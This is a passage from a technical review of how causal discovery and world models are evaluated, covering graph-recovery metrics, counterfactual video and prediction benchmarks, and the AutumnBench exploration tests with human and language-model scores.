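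*Edge accuracy* is the share of possible arrows that the model correctly includes or leaves out. Three variables allow six arrows, and the model is right about three of them, because it includes A → B and leaves out B → A and C → A. Its accuracy is therefore 50%. Reversing B → C counts as two mistakes here, a missing B → C and a false C → B, but as only one in the distance.

Both scores can favour a model that outputs very few arrows. A graph with no arrows is also at distance 2 from A → B → C, and its edge accuracy is 67%, higher than the model's. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) warns that when the true graph is sparse, an empty graph can have a lower distance than one containing many of the real arrows. Researchers therefore often add *precision*, the share of the model's arrows that are real (here one third), and *recall*, the share of the real arrows it found (here one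 half).

Many methods give each possible arrow a score and keep the arrows that score above a threshold. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) evaluates these scores without fixing a threshold. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for A → B, 0.7 for A → C, 0.6 for C → B, 0.4 for B → C, and less for the other two. A threshold of 0.5 gives the graph above. The real arrows, A → B and B → C, are at ranks 1 and 4, where precision is 1/1 and 2/4. A common way to calculate the area is to average these two precisions, which gives 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and in a large graph a random ranking scores about the share of possible arrows that are real.

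These measures treat all mistakes alike, although some matter much more than others. A model that adds A → C to the correct chain can learn from enough data that the extra arrow has no effect, and still predict every intervention correctly. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) gives an example with a distance of 1 and no wrong predictions. Reversing B → C also gives a distance of 1, but the model would then predict that setting B leaves C unchanged. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) proposes counting the pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention. The studies described below do not report this count.

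### Graphs that fit the same observations

Some graphs remain indistinguishable however much an agent observes. For example, A and C are correlated in A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. Without further assumptions about the functions or the noise, each of these graphs can produce any pattern of observations that the others can, so they form a *Markov equivalence class*. The collider A → B ← C is not in this class because its A and C are uncorrelated.

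Setting B at random distinguishes the three graphs. In A → B → C only C responds, in A ← B ← C only A responds, and in A ← B → C both do. If causes act only on the next step, the direction can also be read from time order, because every arrow must run from an earlier value to a later one.

Before counting arrows, an evaluator also has to match the learned variables to the true ones. If a model recovers A → B → C perfectly but the evaluator swaps A and B, the learned graph appears to be B → A → C, at a distance of 3 from the true graph. The evaluator has to match variables by their values, for example by checking which learned number rises and falls with the tilt of a particular domino. Choosing the labels that give the lowest distance doesn't work, because any chain of three variables can be relabelled to match any other.

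### Chemistry with the true variables supplied

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) turned the chemistry environment into a test of graph recovery. In this environment, changing one object's colour can change the colours of others. The paper's version has ten objects, each with a colour and two position coordinates, which gives 30 variables. Positions vary at random and affect nothing else. The model receives the true values of all 30 variables rather than images.

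Their method, causal dynamics learning (CDL), infers an arrow by checking whether hiding one variable makes another harder to predict:

CMI_ij = average of log [ p(s_j′ | a, s) / p(s_j′ | a, s without s_i) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s_j′ is the next value of variable j. CMI stands for conditional mutual information. If hiding variable i lowers the predicted probability of the actual next colour from 0.8 to 0.2, that step contributes log 4, or about 1.39. CDL averages these contributions over recorded steps it did not train on, and draws an arrow from i to j if the average exceeds a small threshold.

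One such test per arrow is enough if the method's assumptions hold, mainly that the model receives the whole state and that no variable affects another within the same step. Testing every pair with separate networks would take about 900 networks. CDL needs only 30, one per predicted variable, because it varies which inputs are hidden while training each network, much as de Haan and colleagues did for imitation learning.

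Wang and colleagues compared CDL with Reg, an older method that learns which inputs to keep, with a penalty for each one kept. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows the accuracy of a trivial graph in which each variable affects only its own next value and the action affects nothing.

| Environment | CDL accuracy | CDL recall | Reg accuracy | Reg recall | Trivial graph's accuracy |
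|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, chain | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 98.9 |
| Chemistry, collider | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 89.1 | 98.0 |
| Chemistry, full graph | 99.1 | 91.7 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 95.1 |
| Robot arm with blocks | 90.2 | 61.2 | 84.4 | 45.9 | – |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most possible arrows are absent from the true graph. In the chemistry environment, only 40 of the 930 possible arrows are real in the chain. Thirty of these link a variable to its own next value, and ten link the action to the colours. With the robot arm, CDL's accuracy was 90.2% even though it missed almost four in ten of the real arrows. Many of the missed arrows involved two blocks that the arm rarely touched.

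A more serious problem with the chain is that none of those 40 arrows connects two objects. Wang and colleagues explain that when B changes colour, C's new colour depends on B's new colour, not its old one, while the scored graph contains only arrows from old values to new ones. The graph therefore omits the link between B and C. Ten unconnected objects would have the same graph, so a perfect score on it is no evidence that CDL discovered the chain.

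The collider is a better test. Setting one of the final object's nine causes does not change the colours of the other eight, so all nine arrows appear in the scored graph. CDL found all nine in each of the three training runs.

Wang and colleagues also dispute what the true graph of the block-pushing environment is. Ke and colleagues drew arrows only from heavier blocks to lighter ones, but a light block against a wall can stop a heavy one. By this argument, every block affects every other, so no arrows are absent from the true graph. Both methods scored 100% on this fully connected graph, but Reg did so with its penalty set to zero, and the result is not evidence of causal discovery because there were no absent arrows to detect.

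All of these scores are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold after training by comparing its graphs with the true one, which nobody could do in an unfamiliar environment. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the threshold, and by that measure Reg did better than CDL with the robot arm (0.893 against 0.805).

### Unseen positions and task reward

Wang and colleagues tested the models outside the training distribution by moving the objects to unfamiliar positions and scoring only the predicted colours. The coordinates stayed within a few hundredths of zero in training, but in the main test they came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000.

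CDL's accuracy in the collider was 97.3% whether positions were familiar or unfamiliar. The accuracy of a model that lets each variable depend on only one other fell from 88.0% to 35.7%, and models that use every input lost 60% to 90% of their accuracy in some of the harder environments. But the graph network did about as well as CDL in the collider when the standard deviation was 100, and in the chain and full graph when it was 10.

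Position has no effect on colour, so this test checks whether a model has learned to ignore an irrelevant input. CausalPPO passed a similar test in CartPole because its designers had removed the misleading inputs, whereas CDL had to learn which ones to drop. A model could pass this test and still have the wrong arrows between colours in its graph.

Wang and colleagues used each frozen model for planning, much as Ke and colleagues had done. The chemistry task gives one point at each step for every object that has its target colour. CDL's policies did better than the other models' policies when positions were unfamiliar. CDL also needed the least data to learn to lift and stack blocks with the robot arm, partly because it discards variables that have no influence on anything the agent can change. Its advantage in learning speed was smaller in the chemistry task, which is easier to learn.

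*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng et al., 2025) uses the same environments but lets the current graph guide which new data the agent collects. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. The paper's framework, empowerment through causal learning (ECL), first learns a graph. The agent then looks for situations where predictions using the graph differ most from predictions using every variable, and ECL updates the graph with the results.

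ECL can infer arrows with CDL's independence test or with a penalty like Reg's. GRADER also uses independence tests. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect graph.

| Chemistry graph | CDL | ECL with CDL's test | Reg | ECL with a penalty | GRADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Collider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
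| Full | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Guided exploration helped most where the original method was weak, as with Reg on the full graph. ECL's and GRADER's best scores on that graph are too close to rank, since each has a spread of 0.01. When positions were unfamiliar, ECL predicted colours better than CDL did, and about as well as when positions were familiar.

ECL with CDL's test also earned the highest task reward in the chemistry, block-pushing and robot-arm environments. However, ECL adds a curiosity bonus to the reward while the policy is learning. When Cao and colleagues removed the bonus in the chemistry tasks, ECL's task reward was only comparable to CDL's. The gain in those tasks seems to come more from the bonus than from the better graph.

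### Dominoes, gears and springs in images

Cao and colleagues also tested ECL on five tasks with image input, using an encoder from an earlier system. ECL earned a higher average reward than that system, but the researchers did not compare ECL's graphs with the true ones. The results are therefore evidence about control. The main evidence on recovering graphs from images comes from a separate study.

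*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, which Ding and colleagues published in October 2026, begins with an encoder that reads a known list of variables from an image, such as the tilt of each domino. The encoder's readings can be systematically off. An intervention might set a domino to a tilt of 20°, for instance, while the encoder reads 17° from the resulting image. The calibration step collects many such pairs by setting each variable in a fixed rotation, then fits a correction curve for each variable:

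T(z) = gz + b + Σ w_l tanh(z − κ_l)

Here z is the encoder's reading. The formula adds several smooth bends to a straight line, with limits on the bends so that the curve always rises. Each reading then has exactly one corrected value, and the model can convert its predictions back into images.

In a comparison with three training runs, calibration reduced the average squared error of the readings by about 42%. In the matched tests, the calibrated and uncalibrated versions recovered the same graphs. A rising curve changes the units of a variable but not which variables are independent of one another. Any benefit from calibration would be in predicting the size of an effect.

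The method first runs independence tests on ordinary images to find which variables share an edge and sometimes which way it points. The agent then picks the variable with the most undirected edges, sets it to random values and records what happens. If setting A changes its neighbour B but setting B does not change A, the arrow runs from A to B. If the agent has set only A and B clearly does not respond, the method counts this as evidence that the arrow runs from B to A. That inference is safe only if the edge is real and the readings are good enough to detect a response.

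Ding and colleagues report two scores for each of eight benchmark columns. They compare their method with CausalVAE, which also learns from labelled variables, and with Brehmer and colleagues' ILCM, which learns from pairs of images taken before and after an intervention. Each cell gives the distance, then the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Benchmark | Ding and colleagues' method | CausalVAE | ILCM |
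|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, simulated from equations | 4 / 0.846 | 6 / 0.313 | 6 / 0.194 |
| Dominoes, simulated physics | 0 / 0.982 | 3 / 0.284 | 2 / 0.294 |
| Pick-and-place | 0 / 0.862 | 3 / 0.516 | 5 / 0.232 |
| Balance | 6 / 0.413 | 8 / 0.475 | 4 / 0.178 |
| Gears | 7 / 0.793 | 8 / 0.522 | 5 / 0.177 |
| Spring | 9 / 0.242 | 11 / 0.213 | 17 / 0.084 |
| Seesaw | 5 / 0.587 | 7 / 0.342 | 8 / 0.231 |
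| CausalWorld | 4 / 0.276 | 11 / 0.013 | 16 / 0.007 |

The method had the lowest distance in six columns and the largest area in seven. Its two perfect distances came from small graphs, with four variables in the physical domino scene and six in pick-and-place. The area of 0.862 for pick-and-place suggests that some false arrows scored higher than real ones, even though the final graph was correct.

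The distance of 4 on CausalWorld is hard to judge without knowing how many arrows there were to find. Ding and colleagues don't report the number of variables for CausalWorld, Spring or Seesaw, so 4 could be a small share of the arrows or all of them. The tiny areas of the other two methods suggest a graph with many possible arrows and few real ones, where an empty graph would also have a low distance. An area of 0.276 would then be much better than chance, but the method still ranked many false arrows above real ones.

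Balance and Gears raise a similar doubt. Ding and colleagues describe controlled versions of these scenes whose true graphs have four and five arrows, respectively. If the benchmark used the same graphs, an empty graph would have scored 4 and 5, better than the method's 6 and 7. Yet in separate experiments on the controlled versions, the method recovered the Balance graph in seven of eight runs and drew no wrong arrows in any of the eight Gears runs. The benchmark may have used different settings, but the study doesn't give enough detail to tell, and its code and data are private.

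### Interventions against more observations

A controlled domino test gives much clearer evidence. Its true graph is a chain of seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp. From 6,000 ordinary images, the method found all six edges but none of their directions. Seven graphs fit those images equally well, because any of the seven variables could be the starting point from which all the arrows lead away.

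Ding and colleagues then added either interventions or the same number of ordinary observations. In all three training runs, the interventions led to the true graph, while the extra observations left all six edges undirected. Both versions used the same 896 interventions for calibration, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data used to find the graph.

Targeting the variable with the most undirected edges was no better than setting the variables in a fixed rotation. The rotation recovered the graph with 1,800 new records in every run, while targeting took 1,800 in one run and 3,600 in the other two. In a repeat with new samples, the targeted strategy used up its budget of 10,800 records in one run and still left an edge undirected. It kept setting the same variable, and a correlation of 0.152, just above the cut-off of 0.15, blocked the decision.

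The rotation had an advantage in this scene because it started with the first variable in the chain. Once the first arrow is known to run from A to B, the next must run from B to C, because the opposite direction would make B a collider, which the ordinary observations had already ruled out. The same reasoning gives the direction of every later edge, so one well-placed intervention can be enough to orient the whole chain. Targeting might do better on a graph with several branches or a different numbering.

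The result also depends on the decision rule. In another test with eight training runs, a rule based on confidence intervals recovered the whole domino graph in every run, while fixed cut-offs like the one above did so in only four.

### Known variables and unknown ones

Ding and colleagues give the method the number of variables and the meaning of each one in advance, and they label the training images with every variable's value. During interventions, the method also receives the identity of the variable the agent set and its new value. It has to learn the graph's arrows and the functions that go with them.

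The task is therefore causal discovery from imperfect measurements. It is harder than CDL's task because errors in reading the images can create or hide correlations. But the researchers have already done the hardest part of starting from pixels, which is deciding what the variables should be. In the physical domino scene, for example, they count a domino as fallen when it ends up tilted by at least 10°. They acknowledge that these yes-or-no events can omit whatever set off a particular fall, and a learner working from unlabelled images would have to discover such a variable.

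ILCM comes closer to that problem because it learns its variables without labels. In the physical domino test, Ding and colleagues used labels only afterwards, to match the learned variables to the true ones. ILCM's larger distances in most columns are therefore not directly comparable. In one diagnostic run on pick-and-place, its learned variables had almost no relation to the true ones, with R² (the share of variation explained) between −0.005 and 0.044. Its reconstructed images were also less accurate than the average training image. With variables that poor, a graph distance can't show whether ILCM would have found the right arrows with better ones.

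## Counterfactual prediction as a test of visual world models

Most world models contain no explicit causal graph to compare with the true one, but researchers can still check whether a model's predictions change correctly when a cause changes. They start with a recorded transition consisting of an image, an action and the next image. They then return to the simulator's state at the first image, change one variable, such as one object's position, and run the simulator again with the same action to produce an altered next image. A model that has learned what depends on the changed variable should predict the altered next image instead of the original one.

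### A causal layer added to eight world models

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a counterfactual prediction test on Ke and colleagues' framework. It covers four domains: three bodies moving under gravity, the colour chemistry environment, and two block environments, one drawn with flat shapes and the other with 3D cubes. The "Physics" domain is the three-body system, so its scores can't be compared with those from Ke and colleagues' block-pushing environment. The eight world models are the autoencoder, variational autoencoder, graph network and modular network, each trained separately with likelihood and contrastive losses.

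An intervention adds an amount Δ to property j of object i:

do(s_ij := s_ij + Δ)

In physics, the default intervention moves one body 3 units along the horizontal axis. *Counterfactual H@1* and *counterfactual MRR* are the usual H@1 and MRR ranking scores, with the altered future as the correct answer.

Ding and colleagues tested whether a causal layer would raise these scores. Their plug-in, based on CausalVAE, sits between the encoder and the transition model. It turns the encoder's code into variables linked by a learned acyclic graph, then turns the result back into an ordinary code. The researchers first train the world model, then freeze it and train the causal layer, using the simulator's true variables where available. Finally, they freeze the encoder and the causal layer and train the transition model further.

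The table averages the counterfactual H@1 of the eight models in each domain.

| Domain | Without plug-in | With plug-in | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-body physics | 12.4 | 23.7 | 7 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 28.3 | 5 | 3 |
| Flat shapes | 45.3 | 48.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8 | 26.9 | 5 | 3 |

Ordinary scores can be far higher than counterfactual ones. In chemistry, the contrastive graph network scored 99.95 on ordinary one-step H@1 but only 13.5 on counterfactual H@1. The plug-in raised the counterfactual score to 25.8 and left the ordinary one unchanged.

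Ding and colleagues report an average improvement of 102.5% in physics. This is the mean of eight relative gains, whose median is about 41%. The autoencoder and the graph network, both with likelihood training, account for more than two thirds of the total. The autoencoder's score rose from 10.5 to 41 and the graph network's from 11 to 41. In chemistry, the plug-in lowered the best model's score from 52.6 to 35.9.

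The small gains are also uncertain. The study's default settings list a single random seed, and the results include no measure of spread. All the counterfactual H@1 scores in physics are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 tests per model. A gain of 2.5 points would then mean about five more correct answers.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the causal layer. In a separate experiment on the contrastive graph network in physics, the original model scored 11.5, the full method scored 31.0, and the method without the causal layer scored 27.7, so most of the gain seems to come from the other changes to training. The study's main results give only 15.0 for what appears to be the same combination of network and plug-in that scored 31.0 here.

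### Why the right answer so often came second

In physics, the autoencoder with likelihood training had a counterfactual H@1 of 10.5 but an MRR of 52.25. If the right answer, the altered future, had ranked second in every miss, the MRR would have been 10.5 + 89.5/2 = 55.25. An MRR of 52.25 means that it ranked second in more than 70% of all tests.

That candidate was probably the original future. The study's main text describes the candidates as factual and counterfactual futures, which would include the original. An appendix instead describes one correct future and an unspecified number of wrong ones from other episodes. The physics scores fit the main text better, because the original future should resemble the altered one much more than a future from another episode would.

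If so, a model that recognised the right episode but chose between its two futures at random would score 50 on H@1 and 75 on MRR. No model reached this level in physics, even with the plug-in. The models' predictions were mostly closer to the original future than to the counterfactual one.

The models may have scored low because they weren't given enough information, rather than because they lacked causal knowledge. Ding and colleagues don't explain how they communicate the intervention to an ordinary world model, whose code has no labelled variables. A model that saw only the original image would correctly predict the original future, and the altered one would usually rank second.

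The chemistry results need a different explanation. The contrastive graph network's counterfactual MRR was 33.0, so when it didn't rank the correct future first, it typically ranked it fourth or fifth. Several other candidates must have been closer to its prediction, and only one of them could have been the original future.

Ding and colleagues don't state whether the chemistry objects had fixed positions across episodes. The near-perfect ordinary scores suggest that positions varied, in which case the score of 99.95 has the flaw that Ke and colleagues found in their own ranking scores. Colour changes are partly random, so the highest achievable counterfactual score is unknown. The gap between 99.95 and 13.5 is a good reason not to rely on ordinary ranking, but it doesn't measure how much causal knowledge the network lacked.

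### One starting frame and two prompts

Many video generators take a starting image and a text prompt, so researchers can describe an intervention in words. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one starting frame and two prompts that differ in a single physical variable. In one example, the frame shows a van driving beside the camera car at the same speed. The camera car accelerates aggressively in one prompt and brakes hard in the other.

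Neither prompt mentions which vehicle ends up ahead. This matters because a prompt can reveal the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that a video model may make an apple fall because it has learned the scene's dynamics or simply because the prompt specified the fall.

The benchmark has 319 pairs of prompts, with frames from recordings of driving and robot arms. It covers six kinds of variable: surface friction, material or medium, obstacles, and the position, force and timing of an action. Cai and colleagues tested nine models, four of them open-source, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the videos. Gemini's judgments agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, close to the 84.0% agreement between humans.

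The judge checks whether the actions in the two videos differ as the prompts require, whether the motion diverges in a physically correct way, whether the background stays the same, and whether the final outcomes differ in the right direction. The paired score is the average of the four pass rates. The judge also scores each video by itself. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Model | Single-video score | Correct difference in outcome | Paired score |
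|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 21.0 | 38.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8 | 14.7 | 32.9 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
| Wan2.2 | 46.1 | 17.2 | 28.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7 | 10.7 | 27.0 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 34.2 | 11.3 | 22.7 |

The outcome column is more informative than the paired score. A model that made the same video for both prompts would pass only one of the four checks, the one on background, and get a paired score of 25%. The four open-source models scored between 22.7% and 32.9%, so their paired scores are little evidence that they responded correctly to the change between prompts.

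Only a small share of the failures involve two convincing videos that don't differ in the right way, although Cai and colleagues conclude that models often make such pairs. In 314 cases both videos passed every individual check, and the outcome was wrong in 8.3% of them. About half of all outcome failures involved an action that never took place. These failures show that the model didn't follow the prompt, but not whether it could have predicted the action's consequences.

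The results varied greatly by variable. Averaged over the nine models, the outcome was correct in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force of an action, 14.2% of those that changed friction and 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models do best when a change has visually dramatic effects, and worst when the variable is invisible in the starting frame. However, they edited some frames that contradicted a prompt, for instance by adding snow, so friction may sometimes have been visible.

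Success with one variable also did not carry over to a similar one. In tests of the distance between vehicles, Grok Imagine got the outcome right in 83% of the acceleration pairs and none of the braking pairs. Each set had 18 scenes, so this difference is too large to be due to chance.

The pass rates are harder to interpret because Cai and colleagues generated only one video per prompt. Video generators can produce different results from the same prompt, and some of those differences might look correct by chance. Running each prompt twice would show how often this happens.

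### Comparing generated videos with a rerun simulation

What-If World has no reference videos, so the judge can check only the general direction of a change. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use simulated scenes, such as domino runs and balls on ramps. They remove, move or resize one object, or change its mass, and then rerun the simulation to get a reference video. They made 2,832 variants of 50 scenes and used 225 of these variants to test nine open-source video models. Each model used the same random seed for both videos in a pair, which reduces chance differences between them.

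The first score measures whether motion appeared or disappeared in the same places as in the reference videos. The second measures whether motion that the intervention should not affect stayed the same. Both divide the area of overlap by the total area covered, so 1 is perfect. The best result across all models and types of change was 0.055 on the first score and 0.304 on the second. When only an object's mass changed, which leaves the starting frame identical, the best result on the first score was 0.036.

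These scores are very low, but the measure is strict, and a ball that rolled correctly along a slightly different path could score almost nothing. Li and colleagues also examined 90 videos in detail. In 84.4% of them, the earliest fault was an unstable scene or a missing or wrongly produced event. For example, one ball might turn into several. Most of these videos went wrong before they could test whether the model understood a longer chain of causes.

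### Questions about what would have happened

CLEVRER, a benchmark of simulated videos of colliding objects, tests counterfactual prediction with questions such as what would have happened if one of the objects had not been there. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a world model that represents each object separately. During training, the model sees only the earliest moment of some objects' recent history and has to infer the rest from the other objects. This is meant to encourage it to learn how objects interact.

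Hiding four objects raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%, and accuracy on all questions from 82.8% to 89.4%. The benefit depended on the encoder. With a different one, hiding two objects raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

The world model extends the original video from 128 to 160 frames, and a separate network learns to answer questions from the resulting codes. The world model never simulates the scene with an object removed. Better answers therefore suggest that the codes contain more useful information about interactions, but they don't show that the world model can predict an altered future.

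Nam and colleagues do not claim that their method recovers true causes, and they did not compare what it learned with a known causal graph. Resani and Shi argue that hiding an object during training is not an intervention on the scene, because it changes what the model sees but not what happens in the world.

### What one image leaves open

A single image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. More frames can reveal its speed, but other conditions, such as a gust of wind, may show only in the outcome. A true counterfactual uses the observed outcome to infer such conditions, which an ordinary prediction about a new action does not do. In the clinic example, too, a patient's failure to recover on one treatment changed the chance that the other would have worked.

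Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, apply this distinction to recorded drives. Suppose a red car pulls out of a side street, and we want to know what the camera would have recorded if our car had accelerated. A driving model usually receives only the video from before the red car appeared and the new route. It can then generate a plausible future in which the red car never appears. The two tasks are:

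Ordinary prediction: p(Y | H, a′)

Counterfactual prediction: p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

Here H is the earlier video, a′ is the new action, Y is the video that follows, and F⁺ is what the camera actually recorded next. Zhang and colleagues reran the same traffic in a simulator with a different route for the car. Two driving models given only H and a′ failed to reproduce the simulator's videos of the new route.

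By this definition, the tests with altered states and paired prompts measure prediction under an intervention rather than counterfactual prediction, because the model doesn't receive the original outcome as evidence. The distinction makes no difference if the simulator is deterministic and the model can see its entire state, but it matters a great deal if part of the state that affects the outcome is hidden.

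*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that ordinary recorded transitions can't determine individual counterfactuals without further assumptions. Suppose action a produces an outcome U, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one possible world, action a′ would also have produced U, and in another it would have produced 1 − U. If a produced 0.9, a′ would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Ordinary data can't distinguish the two worlds, because in both of them each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

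An assumption about the physics can resolve this. If the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, their effects approximately add up. The study therefore estimates the counterfactual outcome as:

observed outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a

For example, a boat ends up at 12 metres when the model predicted 10, because a hidden current pushed it. If the model predicts 4 metres for a different heading, adding the same 2-metre error gives an estimate of 6 metres. In four simulated environments, this correction raised the share of variation explained from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining. It is unreliable when the hidden condition changes the strength of the action, as when a worn motor delivers only part of the commanded force.

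### One correct answer and the rest of the graph

Correctly predicting the effects of changing one variable still leaves much of the causal graph untested. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, but a model has learned A → B and A → C. Changing A affects B and C in both graphs, so the model could predict the result perfectly. Changing B would expose the mistake, because C should change but the model would predict that it stays the same.

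Ding and colleagues' default physics test always moves the same body in the same direction. If the time step is short, gravity has little time to act, so the altered image differs from the original mainly in the position of that body. A model could get the right answer by carrying the shift forward, without having learned that the bodies attract one another.

Ding and colleagues also compare the causal layer's learned graph with the equations for the three-body system. They report that the general patterns agree, but don't count how many arrows are wrong. The equations contain loops, because a body's position affects its velocity, which affects its position. The training method penalises loops in the learned graph, so an exact match is impossible.

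A model can also predict an action's effects accurately without representing everything about how the action works. In a small artificial system, Resani and Shi found that the model with the lowest error in predicted effects, 0.00035, did not represent which object an action affected first. Another model had a higher error, 0.00093, but identified that object in 99.95% of tests.

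## AutumnBench: exploring first, then answering questions about a changed environment

People and many AI agents don't produce a learned graph or a predicted image that a researcher could score. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest that scores only what a learner does. The learner first explores an unfamiliar environment without any reward, then must use what it learned. The paper's set of environments is called AutumnBench.

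AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 × 16 cells, with three tests for each, for a total of 129 tasks. The worlds include simulations of growing plants and strategy games such as Nim, and 17 of them involve chance. The researchers also give a separate, simple example in which the player hunts for treasure by moving a grey probe around a 5 × 5 grid. A blue bar gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest treasure, and clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold.

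### How a test runs

1. The learner finds out which kind of test is coming, which actions it will have and how scoring works. It does not find out the particular question, such as the goal it will have to reach or the rule that will change.
2. It explores for as long as it likes. It can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait for a step or reset the environment to its starting state.
3. When it chooses to move on, the program picks a question and builds a challenge from the original environment.
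4. The learner acts in the challenge, and the program scores the result.

A learner can therefore partly anticipate the test. It can concentrate on what its actions do if it expects to plan, or look for regularities that always hold if it expects a rule to change.

In *masked-frame prediction*, the learner steps through a recording of the same environment that includes the actions taken. Part of the grid is hidden towards the end, and the learner picks the hidden part of the last frame from six options. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

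In *planning*, the learner sees target colours for part of the grid and has to produce them. It can no longer reset the environment, and it scores 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Change detection* uses an environment in which one rule changes partway through. The learner has to report the step t at which this happened. It scores 1 for the true step t* or the step before, and 0 for anything earlier. A late report scores

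1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) · e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

If the rule changes at step 20, a learner scores 0.89 for reporting step 30, 0.71 for step 40 and 0.44 for step 60. In environments with randomness, t* is the first step at which the learner sees something that was impossible under the old rules. The learner therefore has to know which events the old rules made impossible, because an event that was merely unlikely doesn't prove that the rules have changed.

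### One environment from start to finish

Warrier and colleagues publish the notes Claude 4 Sonnet kept during a masked-frame task in environment 6JVMF. The grid is black except for one blue cell. Claude pressed the right arrow and the cell moved left, so it concluded the controls were reversed. The other keys produced a confusing pattern, and at the edge of the grid every key made the cell move back and forth. Claude tried a few clicks, decided they did nothing, and moved on to the test.

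In the recording, the blue cell moved at every step although nobody was pressing a key. The researchers list 6JVMF among the environments that change by themselves, partly at random, so the arrow keys had probably never controlled the cell. Claude could have tested this by waiting for a few steps, but its notes from the exploration phase record no such attempt.

The recording then hid an 8 × 8 region and showed three clicks inside it. Several blue cells later appeared outside the region, which suggests that clicks can add cells after all. Claude chose the option whose blue cells matched the clicked positions. This was poor reasoning, because Claude had seen blue cells move at every step and the last click came nine steps before the final frame.

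Claude also made a simpler mistake in its notes. It described a move from (7, 7) to (6, 7) as "left" while exploring, but as "up" during the test. So at least some of its trouble came from misreading the grid.

### Comparing very different learners

People and models all answer by choosing actions, so the evaluator never needs to see a causal graph, a code or a predicted image. A person can use intuition, a language model can write notes, and a world model can run simulations.

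Warrier and colleagues describe how a model that predicts only the next frame could take all three tests. To predict a masked frame, it would simulate many continuations, discard those that contradict the visible cells, and pick the option that occurs most often in the rest. To detect a change, it would report the first frame that is much more surprising than the model's own uncertainty predicts. To plan, it would search through simulated actions.

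The researchers tested an agent with the true simulator in this way, but not a learned world model such as Dreamer. Although the agent knew the rules perfectly, it did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of task. The researchers describe it as an upper bound for next-frame predictors on two of the tests, but its methods were crude. For example, it detected a change by running the old and new rules with the same actions and looking for the first difference, even though two runs of a random environment can differ under identical rules.

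### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The ICML 2026 version, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, compares 517 people with five language models. Three of these, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were already in the October 2025 version. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, to see whether newer models had solved the benchmark. The table gives percentages from the 2026 version. The random agent's overall and change-detection scores are estimates based on its published results.

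| Learner | Overall | Masked frames | Planning | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 19.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 |
| Random agent, 1,000 steps | at least 24 | 16.7 | 39.9 | at least 16 |

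People did better than the original models on every kind of task. The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem, not the average, because the researchers wanted it to represent someone making a serious effort. The human score on a right-or-wrong question is therefore 1 even if only five of the 20 people answer it correctly. Each model had only one attempt. The gap is probably real, given its size, but this way of scoring exaggerates it.

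Within 1,000 steps, the random agent reached the planning goal 39.9% of the time, more often than any of the 2025 models. It also triggered the rule change 80% of the time. Since the formula gives even a very late report about 0.2, an agent that acted at random and then reported its last step would score at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% on change detection. The language models probably took far fewer steps, so a fair comparison would limit the random agent to the same number. Without that comparison, a planning score of 20% or a change-detection score of 10% is little evidence that a model learned anything about the environment.

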